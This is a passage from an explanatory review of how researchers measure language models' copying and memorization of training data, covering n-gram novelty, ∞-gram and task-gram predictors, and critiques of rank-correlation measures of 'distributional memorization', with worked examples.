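The original plan was to use the Pile's validation set, text held back from training, as the human baseline. But a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, which made human writing look far less original than it was.

Larger models copied somewhat more. Merrill and colleagues used Rusty-DAWG to find the longest match at each token. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the human text.

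The way a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities affected novelty more than model size did. Many chat systems lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of novel 10-grams from the 12-billion-parameter model fell from 93 to 71 percent. Novelty figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar settings. Many of the copied passages were software licenses and boilerplate code, including a 64-token passage from the Apache License that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

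### Novelty and creativity

Several researchers have used n-gram novelty to measure creativity. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index. For each length L, they calculate the share of a text's words that are not part of any phrase of at least L words that matches web text, then add up these shares over a range of lengths. For example, if a ten-word sentence contains one six-word phrase from the web and no other match of five or more words, its share is 40 percent for L = 5 and L = 6, and 100 percent for L = 7 and above.

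The index, measured against 900 million web documents, was on average 66 percent higher for professional writers and historical figures than for language models. Training models on human preferences, the usual way to turn them into assistants, lowered their index by 30 percent. The drop was only 9 percent when Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, so this training seems to have reduced variety in the models' wording more than in their content. The human texts were novels, popular poems and famous speeches, so the gap between ordinary writers and models may well be smaller.

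Whether the index's name is accurate depends on what readers think of the novel phrases. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages from the New Yorker and in passages by OLMo models on similar content. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and thought it made sense, both by itself and in context. Novel expressions were more likely to count as creative, but writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91 percent of the time.

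That figure overstates the measure's weakness. The writers called only about 7 percent of the expressions original, so even a perfect measure would have had well over half of its top quarter rejected. A more serious problem is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One of them was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for its blunt honesty, although the words are common. In the OLMo models' text, but not in human text, more novel expressions were also less likely to fit their context, so a model can raise its score by writing badly.

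In a separate test by Saakyan and colleagues, the Creativity Index did help predict which of two passages experts preferred, but it added nothing significant once they also used a count of original expressions picked out by GPT-5.

### How long a match has to be

A match of eight tokens may be a coincidence, and a match of fifty usually is not, but no single cutoff works for every match because some word sequences are more likely than others to occur in the corpus anyway.

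Merrill and colleagues derive a rough limit on the chance that n tokens of new text match an n-gram in a corpus. If each new token has a probability of at most q given the tokens before it, the chance that the next n tokens equal one particular n-gram is at most qⁿ. A corpus of C tokens contains at most C different n-grams, so the chance that the new text matches any of them is at most C × qⁿ. To allow for predictable words, they assume that only 90 percent of tokens are uncertain, each with a probability of at most about 0.29, and that the rest are fixed. The limit then becomes C × 0.29^(0.9n).

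For the Pile's 334 billion tokens, the limit exceeds 1 for matches of up to about 23 tokens, so it cannot rule out coincidence at those lengths. At 30 tokens it is below 1 in 1,000. The corpus behind OLMo 2 is fourteen times as large, at 4.6 trillion tokens, but this raises the 23-token threshold by only two or three tokens. Predictability has a much larger effect. If every token had a probability of 0.93, as might be the case in a standard license, a match in the Pile would have to be about 370 tokens long before the limit fell below 1.

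The assumed probabilities are guesses, so a better check is to run the same search on text the model cannot have copied. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests its own version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure on sentences that do not occur in full in the training data. The longest matches within these sentences still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and one reached 49. A highlighted seven-token phrase in a model's answer is therefore about as long as the longest match one would expect in any sentence.

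In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for memorization. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. Half of the passages came from entries dated before the model's training data cutoff and half from later entries.

| Length of continuation | Reproduced, earlier entries | Rate expected without memorization |
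|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent memorization is predictable text. At 50 tokens, almost none is, and even the figure of 0.04 percent is too high, because it comes from a single later passage whose text turned out to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for each kind of text based on what the model does with comparable text it has not seen. This takes more work than choosing a fixed length, but claims about short matches seem to need it.

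When a model's training data is secret, researchers can use human writing as a baseline. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, searched a 10-terabyte copy of the web for strings of at least 50 characters from the answers of commercial chat models. Matching strings made up 7 to 15 percent of the models' text, while the typical human text on the same tasks contained none. They also asked the models to write news articles about real events, and the overlap was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for later ones. Overlap for later events is more likely to be accidental, although a model can also reuse text from older articles when writing about a new event.

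Even a match too long to be a coincidence may be of little interest. When Barmina and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write without a prompt, 41 percent of its texts contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. Of 100 such texts they inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. When they used everyday sentences as prompts, fewer than 1 percent of any tested model's texts contained a match that long.

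## Predicting text from corpus counts alone

Few answers contain a long passage copied from the training data, but an answer can follow the statistics of a corpus without copying any of it. To test for this, researchers compare the language model with a much simpler predictor that uses only counts of phrases in the corpus. If the two give high probabilities to the same answers, the counts may explain the model's behavior. The result depends heavily on which predictor they choose, because some use only the last few words of a question.

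### n-gram models

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. It estimates the probability of a word w after a context c with one division:

P(w | c) = C(c followed by w) / C(c),

where C is the number of times a phrase occurs in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times. A 2-gram model therefore gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or 0.33, after "I".

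The main weakness of the method is sparsity. Most possible phrases never occur, even in a large corpus, and the model gives them a probability of zero. Jurafsky and Martin list the pair counts for eight words that go well together, including "eat", "lunch" and "food", and half of the 64 possible pairs never occur in the data. "Lunch to" is one of the missing pairs, so a model built from these counts gives a probability of zero to any sentence containing "lunch to go".

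Longer contexts make sparsity worse. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of "I was born in Yokohama and went to a high school in Tokyo". The sentence must be true of many people, but it had no exact match on Google in December 2023. Short contexts occur more often but leave out information. After "London is the biggest city in", a 3-gram model predicts the next word from "city in" alone, so "London" has no effect. *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the largest realistic n at 4 or 5.

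### The ∞-gram model

That limit applies if n has to be the same everywhere. The ∞-gram model of Liu and colleagues instead uses the longest ending of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If s is that ending, the formula is

P∞(w | preceding text) = C(s followed by w) / C(s).

The effective n is the number of tokens in s plus one, and it changes from one position to the next.

Suppose a text begins "On Tuesday the mayor of Vienna opened a bridge over the", and each word is one token. The counts in this table are invented.

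| Ending of the text | Occurrences | Followed by "Danube" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| over the | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.001 |
| bridge over the | 60,000 | 420 | 0.007 |
| a bridge over the | 21,000 | 210 | 0.01 |
| opened a bridge over the | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Vienna opened a bridge over the | 0 | – | – |

The longest ending that occurs in the corpus is "opened a bridge over the". It has five words, so the effective n is 6, and the ∞-gram model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.15. A 5-gram model would use "a bridge over the" and give it 0.01.

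Moving to a shorter context is called backoff. Traditional n-gram models back off whenever a word has never followed the context, but the ∞-gram model backs off only when the context is missing from the corpus. Suppose "opened a bridge over the" appears in the corpus but is never followed by "canal", and "canal" follows 630 of the 21,000 occurrences of "a bridge over the". Traditional backoff uses the shorter context and gives "canal" a probability of 630/21,000, or 0.03, while the ∞-gram model gives it zero.

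Exactly one word follows each of the 40 occurrences of the context, so the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1 with "canal" at zero. Traditional backoff also gives some probability to "canal" and every other unseen word, so the total exceeds 1 unless a further step scales the numbers down. Some researchers accept a total above 1. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses infini-gram's counts with a rule called Stupid Backoff, which multiplies the estimate by 0.4 for each word it removes from the context. "Canal" would get 0.012. The rule never produces a zero, but its scores are not true probabilities.

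### How well counts predict human text

Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on the Pile's validation set, using counts from the training set. They took 50 documents from each of the Pile's sources, cut each one to 1,024 tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the actual next token had a predicted probability above 0.5. The ∞-gram model was correct for 47 percent of tokens, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model.

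The median effective n was 7, and the ∞-gram model was more accurate when the effective n was higher. It was correct over 75 percent of the time when the effective n was 16 or more. For more than half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matched context, and accuracy on these tokens also reached 75 percent. The number of times the context occurred had little effect on accuracy.

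Some of this accuracy probably comes from text that many documents share. Liu and colleagues removed a training document only if at least 80 percent of its 13-grams also appeared in the test data, so a software license that appears in the test data would remain in the training data if it was part of a longer page. The 47 percent figure also averages very different sources, including computer code and emails, so the figure for ordinary prose could be quite different.

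A second experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took a weighted average of the probabilities from the ∞-gram model and from neural language models, which use learned parameters, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the actual next token, and is 1 for a perfect predictor. With counts from the Pile and RedPajama, averaging reduced the gap between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's perplexity and 1 by 23 percent on the Pile's test set. On Wikipedia articles newer than both corpora, it reduced the gap by 0 to 6 percent, depending on the month, or by 3 to 20 percent with a more elaborate weighting method. The comparison is rough because the two test sets contain different kinds of text, but counts seem to help most where new text shares its wording with the corpus.

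Predicting text well from counts also requires a very large corpus. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested several count-based predictors, including one that uses suffix arrays, on 529 million tokens of simple synthetic stories. With contexts of up to 32 tokens, these predictors performed far worse than transformers, the type of neural network that most language models use.

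Simple statistics can match many of a neural model's next-word predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers with sets of rules based on n-gram counts. The rules' top prediction agreed with the transformer's for 79 percent of tokens in a corpus of simple stories and 68 percent in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues had neural models write text and found that their ∞-gram model, which used counts from the Pile, agreed more often with the output of models trained on the Pile than with that of Llama 2.

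### Why nearby words are not enough for questions

The ∞-gram model is good at completing long words, common phrases and names. For example, it correctly predicts "inity College" after "educated at Tr". But Liu and colleagues found it poor at tasks that require recalling facts, such as predicting the first token of a name. In this example, the text already includes "Tr", so the model doesn't have to recall which college the person attended.

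Liu and colleagues also mention evidence that the ∞-gram model can greatly outperform the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge. The test's format may explain the apparent contradiction. In LAMA, the model fills in a missing word in short statements such as "Dante was born in ...", and a large corpus may well contain those exact words, while it rarely contains the exact wording of quiz questions.

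Suppose the prompt is "Which river flows through the capital of Austria? Answer: the" and its longest ending found in the corpus is "? Answer: the". The ∞-gram model then predicts whatever usually follows those words on quiz and homework pages, and neither "river" nor "Austria" affects the result. The bridge example had the same problem because "Vienna" was just outside the matched context.

A larger corpus helps only if it contains the question in nearly the same words, and researchers try to avoid testing on such questions. Wang and colleagues checked that the Pile and their test sets shared no 8-grams or 14-grams. Taken literally, this means a matched context can cover at most seven words of a test item. Their slides give another example, "The color of the sky is the same as the". A corpus may contain many sentences about the color of the sky and many about the color of the ocean, but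 if this exact wording is rare, the counts of what follows it are of little use.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the ∞-gram model as its count-based predictor for question answering. Low agreement between the language model and the ∞-gram model is hard to interpret, because the language model may be going beyond the corpus statistics or the ∞-gram model may have missed the relevant ones.

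### The task-gram table

Wang and colleagues therefore count pairs of phrases that appear anywhere in the same document. Since most pairs are unrelated, they first list the ones that seem relevant to the task in a table called a task-gram table. The idea comes from the phrase tables of older translation systems, which listed phrases in one language with their translations in another.

The list starts from examples with known answers. A program forms every pair of one n-gram from an example's input and one from its output. It then uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the lists a and b of the two phrases by their cosine similarity,

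cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), this is 4 / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. A pair enters the table if its similarity is above a chosen threshold and the two phrases are not identical.

For English-to-Spanish translation, the published examples include "new law" paired with "nueva ley". For trivia questions, the program always uses the whole answer as the output phrase. For a question about which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face", the pairs include "feel like making" with "roberta flack".

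The task-gram model then assigns each pair a probability:

P(output phrase | input phrase) = C(input phrase and output phrase in the same document) / C(input phrase).

The example below uses invented numbers to show the calculation for the river question, with "Danube" as the answer and a threshold of 0.75.

| Input phrase | Similarity to "Danube" | Occurrences | Documents that also contain "Danube" | Task-gram probability |
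|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows | 0.80 | 300 | 0 | dropped |
| river flows through | 0.82 | 40,000 | 1,200 | 0.03 |
| flows through the | 0.76 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.01 |
| through the capital | 0.73 | – | – | below threshold |
| the capital of | 0.71 | – | – | below threshold |
| capital of Austria | 0.79 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0.20 |

The phrase "capital of Austria", which the ∞-gram model could not use, has the highest value. The order of the phrases and the distance between them do not matter. This makes the task-gram model better suited to questions, but a long book about Europe also counts as a match if it mentions the capital of Austria in one chapter and the Danube in another.

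### Why the probabilities need not add up to one

The task-gram values for a phrase need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities in the usual sense. In an n-gram model, the next-word probabilities add up to 1 because each occurrence of the context has exactly one next word, but a document can contain any number of output phrases. Suppose the table also pairs "capital of Austria" with "Vienna", found together in 5,400 documents, and with "Mozart", found together in 2,700. The three values are then 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 1.10, so the 0.20 for "Danube" does not mean that it has a 20 percent chance of being the answer. For a phrase that rarely appears with any of its paired answers, the sum could be close to zero.

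The two counts also come from different tools. Wang and colleagues took the pair counts from What's In My Big Data, because infini-gram's sampling can miss rare pairs, and took the single-phrase counts from infini-gram. What's In My Big Data counts documents, while infini-gram counts occurrences. If the 9,000 occurrences of "capital of Austria" are spread over 6,000 documents, "Danube" appears in 30 percent of those documents, but the formula gives 0.20. The tools also treat capital letters differently. A lowercase query for "capital of austria" would find every document containing the phrase in What's In My Big Data but almost no matches in infini-gram, so the formula could even give a value above 1.

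These inconsistencies vary from phrase to phrase, so they can change the order of the values, which is all that a rank correlation depends on. In translation, for example, the value for "Morgen" and "Tomorrow" is the number of documents with both words divided by the count of "Morgen". Most pages with "Morgen" are presumably entirely in German, and the word also means "morning", so the value can be low even though the translation is correct. It also depends heavily on how much bilingual text the corpus contains.

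### How the construction affects the results

Wang and colleagues built their tables from different material for each task. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K of grade-school word problems with worked solutions.

| Task | Source of the pairs | Similarity thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | about 20 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for 2- to 5-grams |
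| TriviaQA | its training set | 0.75 for 3-grams, 0.65 for 5-grams |
| MMLU | its test set | 0.75 for 3-grams, 0.65 for 5-grams |
| GSM8K | its test set | not reported |

The thresholds are lower for longer phrases because close matches between them are less common. For translation, Wang and colleagues used an embedding model designed to compare languages. For the other tasks they used E5, a general-purpose model. According to the documentation for one version, Hugging Face's *e5 large*, similarity scores normally lie between about 0.7 and 1.0. If the version Wang and colleagues used is similar, a threshold of 0.65 lets nearly everything through, and 0.75 is not strict either.

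Some of the published pairs suggest that this happened. A question about a tropical plant yields the pair "grows several feet" and "tapioca", although the phrase could describe thousands of plants. Some MMLU pairs even contain wrong answers. A question about the checks a child needs before a vaccination yields a pair with "allergy to eggs", but the correct option is "previous seizures". The counts for such pairs measure how often a topic appears with one of the options, right or wrong.

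Wang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA analysis with thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the trend across model sizes stayed the same, though all three thresholds are in the lower part of E5's usual range. They also acknowledge that the quality of the pairs is highly sensitive to the filtering method.

Wang and colleagues used test sets because MMLU has very little training data and they added GSM8K under time pressure during peer review. This does not leak answers to the language model, which never sees the table, but it makes the tasks harder to compare, because a test question counts only through pairs that are in the table. A TriviaQA test question counts only if some training question has the same answer and shares a phrase with it. That favors popular subjects, about which the corpus probably also has more text. For MMLU and GSM8K, the table automatically includes every sufficiently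 similar pair in the test set. The selection of questions could therefore explain some of the difference between trivia and the other tasks.

Dropping pairs that never co-occur in the corpus, such as "Which river flows" and "Danube", also removes useful evidence from the analysis. If a language model is confident of the right answer despite the missing pair, it has probably learned the answer from differently worded text or worked it out. If it usually fails on these questions, it may well depend on co-occurrence.

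When the ∞-gram model gives a token of the answer a probability of zero, Wang and colleagues ignore that token, which has the same effect as setting its probability to one. The whole answer gets zero only if every token does. This rule can raise an answer's score when the answer has less support in the corpus. Suppose the answer "Danube" consists of the tokens "Dan" and "ube", and "ube" has a probability of 0.4 after "Dan". If "Dan" has a probability of 0.02, the answer gets 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. If "Dan" never follows the matched context, the answer gets 1 × 0.4, or 0.4, which is 50 times as high.

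This problem is most likely at the first token of a name, where the ∞-gram model is weakest. It probably puts the ∞-gram model at a disadvantage in Wang and colleagues' comparison with the task-gram model, though only a new calculation could show by how much. Stupid Backoff would have been a simple alternative because it gives an unseen token a low score instead of a perfect one.

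## Distributional memorization and how it is measured

Distributional memorization compares the task-gram or ∞-gram probabilities of the correct answers with the ones a language model gives them. Wang and colleagues define it as Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, between the two sets of log probabilities:

Mem(model, corpus | task) = ρ(log P_corpus(Y | X), log P_model(Y | X))

X and Y are the input and output phrases of every pair that appears in both a test item and the task-gram table. P_corpus is either the task-gram probability or the ∞-gram probability, depending on the version of the measure. P_model is the language model's probability for the output phrase, given a short instruction, the whole question, and any part of the correct answer that comes before the phrase. For the river question, the task-gram model predicts "Danube" from a phrase such as "capital of Austria", while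 the language model predicts it from the full question.

The measure uses only the model's probabilities for correct answers, which it compares across questions. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because the two names occur together so often. The counts have influenced this answer, but the calculation includes only the model's probability for "Canberra", not its probability for "Sydney".

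A more common way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up differences over all possible outputs. In their slides, Wang and colleagues say that the huge number of possible n-grams is the obstacle to using it, and that rank correlation takes the least computation. The divergence also requires probabilities that add up to 1, which task-gram values often don't. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it doesn't have this requirement, and the logarithms in the formula don't affect the result.

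### Rank correlation for six answers

To calculate ρ, a program ranks the answers by each set of probabilities and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each answer. With n answers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The table below uses invented numbers. The values for "Danube" are the ones from the earlier examples.

| Input phrase | Answer | Task-gram probability | Rank | Model's probability | Rank | d² |
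|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrote Pride and Prejudice | Jane Austen | 0.45 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| painted Guernica | Picasso | 0.40 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| currency of Japan | yen | 0.30 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| capital of Burkina Faso | Ouagadougou | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 6 | 4 |
| capital of Austria | Danube | 0.20 | 5 | 0.57 | 5 | 0 |
| invented dynamite | Alfred Nobel | 0.12 | 6 | 0.62 | 4 | 4 |

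The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the ranks in one list are of little use for predicting the ranks in the other. If the model's probability for "Jane Austen" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, ρ would stay the same, but the more familiar Pearson's correlation would change because it uses the values themselves.

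Six answers are too few to rule out chance. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, and 98 of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.71 in one direction or the other. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong between two unrelated rankings, is 98/720, or 0.14. Wang and colleagues call a correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With thousands of pairs, even a correlation of 0.03 can meet that standard.

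### Pairs from the same question

The usual p-value assumes that the pairs are independent, but one question often supplies several. The published examples include five pairs from the question about Roberta Flack, which link her name to "feel like making", "first time ever", "time ever saw", "ever saw face" and "love first time". The task-gram probabilities of these pairs can differ, but the model's probability for "roberta flack" is always computed from the whole question, so the same prediction enters the correlation five times.

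Test scores raise the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, a group counts as one observation. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as

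design effect = 1 + r × (average group size − 1),

where r is the correlation between members of the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For a correlation between two variables, r is roughly the product of the variables' within-group correlations. The within-group correlation of the model's probabilities is 1 if each question has only one answer phrase. Suppose that of the task-gram probabilities is 0.5 and each question supplies five pairs. The design effect is then 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so 10,000 pairs contain about as much information as 3,333 independent ones. A correlation of 0.03 would have a p-value of about 0.003 with 10,000 independent pairs, but about 0.08 with 3,333. A correlation of 0.3 would be significant in both cases. The repeated pairs are therefore unlikely to account for a strong result, but they make it hard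 to reliably separate weak correlations that are just significant from those that fall just short.

They also give more weight to questions with more pairs. One remedy is to average the task-gram values for each question and use one point per question. Another is to keep all the pairs but calculate the p-value by shuffling whole questions.

### The Kendall distance and distributional generalization

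Wang and colleagues define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization. A lower correlation therefore counts as more generalization, even without separate evidence that the model has learned a rule or can apply one to new cases.

On the GSM8K word problems, they found no significant correlation and instead reported the normalized Kendall distance, which is the fraction of pairs of data points that the two lists put in opposite orders. The six answers in the table form 15 pairs. "Picasso" and "yen" are in opposite orders, as are all three pairs formed from "Ouagadougou", "Danube" and "Alfred Nobel", so the distance is 4/15, or about 0.27. The distance is 0 for identical orders, 1 for reversed orders, and 0.5 on average for unrelated orders.

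Using the Kendall distance instead does not solve the problem of significance, because it is a rescaled rank correlation. Kendall's τ equals 1 minus twice the distance. When Spearman's correlation is indistinguishable from zero, the Kendall distance is usually indistinguishable from 0.5. For 1,000 independent points in two unrelated orders, the distance falls between about 0.48 and 0.52 in 95 percent of cases. GSM8K has roughly that many test questions, so a small increase from one model size to the next may be noise. A distance well above 0.5 would mean that the model is less confident of the answers that have more support in the corpus, and it's hard to see why generalization should have that effect.

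Two pairs with the same question and answer have the same model probability, so the model's list does not order them, and the distance also depends on how the program counts such ties.

For translation, where the correlation was also not significant, Wang and colleagues counted the n-gram pairs in a model's translations that never appear together in any pretraining document. This measure is based on the text the model wrote, whereas the other two are based on its probabilities for correct answers. As with other novelty measures, bad writing can raise the count. "Generalization" therefore refers to different quantities for different tasks, which complicates comparisons between tasks.

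### From a correlation to a claim about memorization

In their slides, Wang and colleagues describe distributional memorization as "Memorize without understanding". In their example about the color of the sky, a model that understood that the sky and the ocean are both blue could give "ocean" a high probability even though the corpus rarely compares the two. Understanding can therefore make a model's probabilities differ from the corpus statistics.

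That much is convincing. But to classify a whole task by its correlation, one has to accept three premises:

1. The counts approximate what the model saw about each test item.
2. A high correlation means that the model reproduces the statistics of its corpus.
3. A low correlation means that the model generalizes.

The counts are an imperfect record of what the model saw, even apart from the problems with matching words and tokens. A task-gram probability is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much text it is based on. The value is 0.6 if a phrase occurs five times and the answer appears in three of those documents, and also if the phrase occurs 100,000 times and the answer appears in 60,000. A model has had far more opportunity to learn the second association and will probably be more confident of it.

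Counts from one corpus can also predict the behavior of models trained on another. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* predicted models' word probabilities from corpus counts and a measure of word similarity. Some of the models were trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages. Counts from the other corpus fit almost as well as counts from the corpus a model was trained on. The two corpora probably overlap, since the Pile includes a similar collection of web pages, and common words are used similarly in most English text. Counts for rare facts may well differ more between corpora. Still, a correlation with counts from the Pile is weak evidence that a model learned something from the Pile in particular.

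Suppose a model has seen a text only once and can repeat it exactly. A single web page names the builder of a village church's organ, and the model gives that name a probability of 0.95 when someone asks. The phrase "the church organ" occurs 50,000 times in the corpus, but only once in a document with the builder's name, so the task-gram probability is 1/50,000. The answer ranks near the bottom by task-gram probability and near the top by model probability. This lowers the correlation and makes the model appear to generalize, although it is repeating a page from memory. The ∞-gram version can give the opposite result. If the question ends with the same unusual words that precede the name on the page, the matched context occurs only once in the corpus, followed by the name. The ∞-gram probability is then 1, and the same copying raises the correlation.

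A high correlation can also occur without memorization. Suppose a model has learned a general procedure for addition but is more reliable with small numbers. It would be more confident that 7 + 5 is 12 than that 418 + 173 is 591. The numbers 7, 5 and 12 also appear together in far more documents than 418, 173 and 591 do. Because the easier problems are also more common, the model's confidence would closely follow the counts even if it computed every answer.

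Answer length can have a similar effect. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a one-token answer gets 0.8 and a three-token answer gets 0.51. Longer phrases also tend to be rarer in the corpus. Length alone can therefore produce a positive correlation between frequency and probability when a test mixes short and long answers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* avoids this by using only words that are single tokens for every model it tests. Studies of question answering could at least compare answers of equal length, though separating difficulty from frequency takes more elaborate checks.

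### Why a low correlation is not enough

The third premise fares worst. Consider a model that is nearly certain of all six answers in the table above:

| Answer | Rank by task-gram probability | Model's probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 1 | 0.996 | 4 |
| Picasso | 2 | 0.993 | 6 |
| yen | 3 | 0.998 | 2 |
| Ouagadougou | 4 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Danube | 5 | 0.994 | 5 |
| Alfred Nobel | 6 | 0.997 | 3 |

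The squared differences now add up to 44, and ρ is −0.26. By the definition, this model generalizes more than the less certain one, even though it may have memorized all these answers and its ranking depends on differences of a few thousandths. Larger models are nearly certain of more answers, so on an easy test the correlation could fall with model size for this reason alone.

A model that is too weak for the task can also have a correlation near zero. The extreme case is an untrained network, whose parameters are random. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* includes such networks, and word frequency has little or no effect on their predictions. By the definition, they would generalize better than any trained model whose probabilities follow the counts. The Pythia models solve so few GSM8K problems that a low correlation there may reflect failure more than reasoning.

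The correlation can also be low because the table of pairs links phrases that have little to do with the question. This adds a lot of noise to the task-gram probabilities, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.6 but half of the variation in the task-gram ranks is random error, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42. If three quarters of the variation is error, it will be about 0.30. Two tasks could therefore show very different correlations just because one has a better table, even if the model depends on its corpus equally in both.

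Besides individual correlations, Wang and colleagues look at how performance and correlation change with model size. They attribute an improvement in performance to memorization if the correlation also increases, and to generalization if it falls. This is a better test than a single correlation, since a model that improves is at least learning something about the task. But the correlation can also fall because the model now assigns high probability to most of its answers, or because it follows a corpus statistic that the table leaves out.

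For a low correlation to be persuasive evidence against distributional memorization, the same counts should predict the answers of another model, or of an earlier version of the same model, which would show that the table of counts works. The model's probabilities should also vary enough to be ranked meaningfully. The most direct evidence would be good accuracy on questions whose answers have little or no support in the corpus, though the model could still have learned those answers from differently worded text.

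### How the correlation changes during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to follow how the correlation changes as a single model trains. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* does this for 1,418 combinations of model and checkpoint. It covers transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text differently from transformers.

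| Models | Parameters | Training corpus | Training runs | Steps covered | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | the Pile | 10 for each size up to 410 million, 1 for each larger size | 0 to 143,000 | 2 million |
| Open-GPT2 | 117 and 345 million | OpenWebText | 4 for each size | 0 to 400,000 | 0.5 million |
| Parc-Pythia, Parc-Mamba, Parc-RWKV | 130 to 169 million | OpenWebText | 6 for each design | 10 to 4,000 | 0.5 million |

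Each model predicted one word in each of 77,999 web sentences, none of which appears in either training corpus. The study then compared the models' log probabilities with those computed from 1-gram to 5-gram counts. Most of its results use Pearson's correlation, but it also reports Spearman's.

In every group of models, the correlation with 1-gram counts (word frequency) peaked first, followed by the correlation with 2-gram counts, and so on for longer n-grams. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell furthest in the larger models. The three designs behaved almost identically. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93.

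A second analysis predicted the models' log probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability, and the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. At their peak during training, these three predictors together accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The figure later dropped, but stayed at 50 percent or more even in the largest models. In all but the two smallest Pythia models, the predictors already explained at least half of the variation by step 64, after less than 0.05 percent of training. The link that Biderman and colleagues found between term frequency and accuracy on facts appeared far later in training.

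These results are evidence against treating a falling correlation as a sign of generalization. The 5-gram counts show that the model was, at least in part, shifting from one corpus statistic to a more detailed one. A researcher who had only word frequencies would see the correlation rise, peak and fall, and might conclude that the model first memorized and then generalized. The same shift could be happening whenever a correlation falls and nobody has tested longer or more distant patterns. However, the larger Pythia models improved on standard tests at about the time the three simple predictors became somewhat less predictive, so they were probably also learning something more complex.

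*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) gives better evidence for that view. It used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. The Spearman correlation between Pythia's probabilities and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Over the same range, the models' rankings generally came closer to people's choices, so weaker performance cannot explain the lower correlation. Correlations were also lower for models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates, especially small models, which suggests that repeated text makes a small model follow n-gram statistics more closely.

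In *Language Model Behavioral Phases*, 5-gram probability had a stronger effect on larger models than on smaller ones, whereas Jacobs and Grobol found a weaker correlation for larger models. This is likely because many of the sentences they tested have no five-word match in Wikipedia. Stupid Backoff then uses a shorter context, so a "5-gram" score may depend on only two or three words, and larger models rely less on such short sequences.

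### Trivia questions during training

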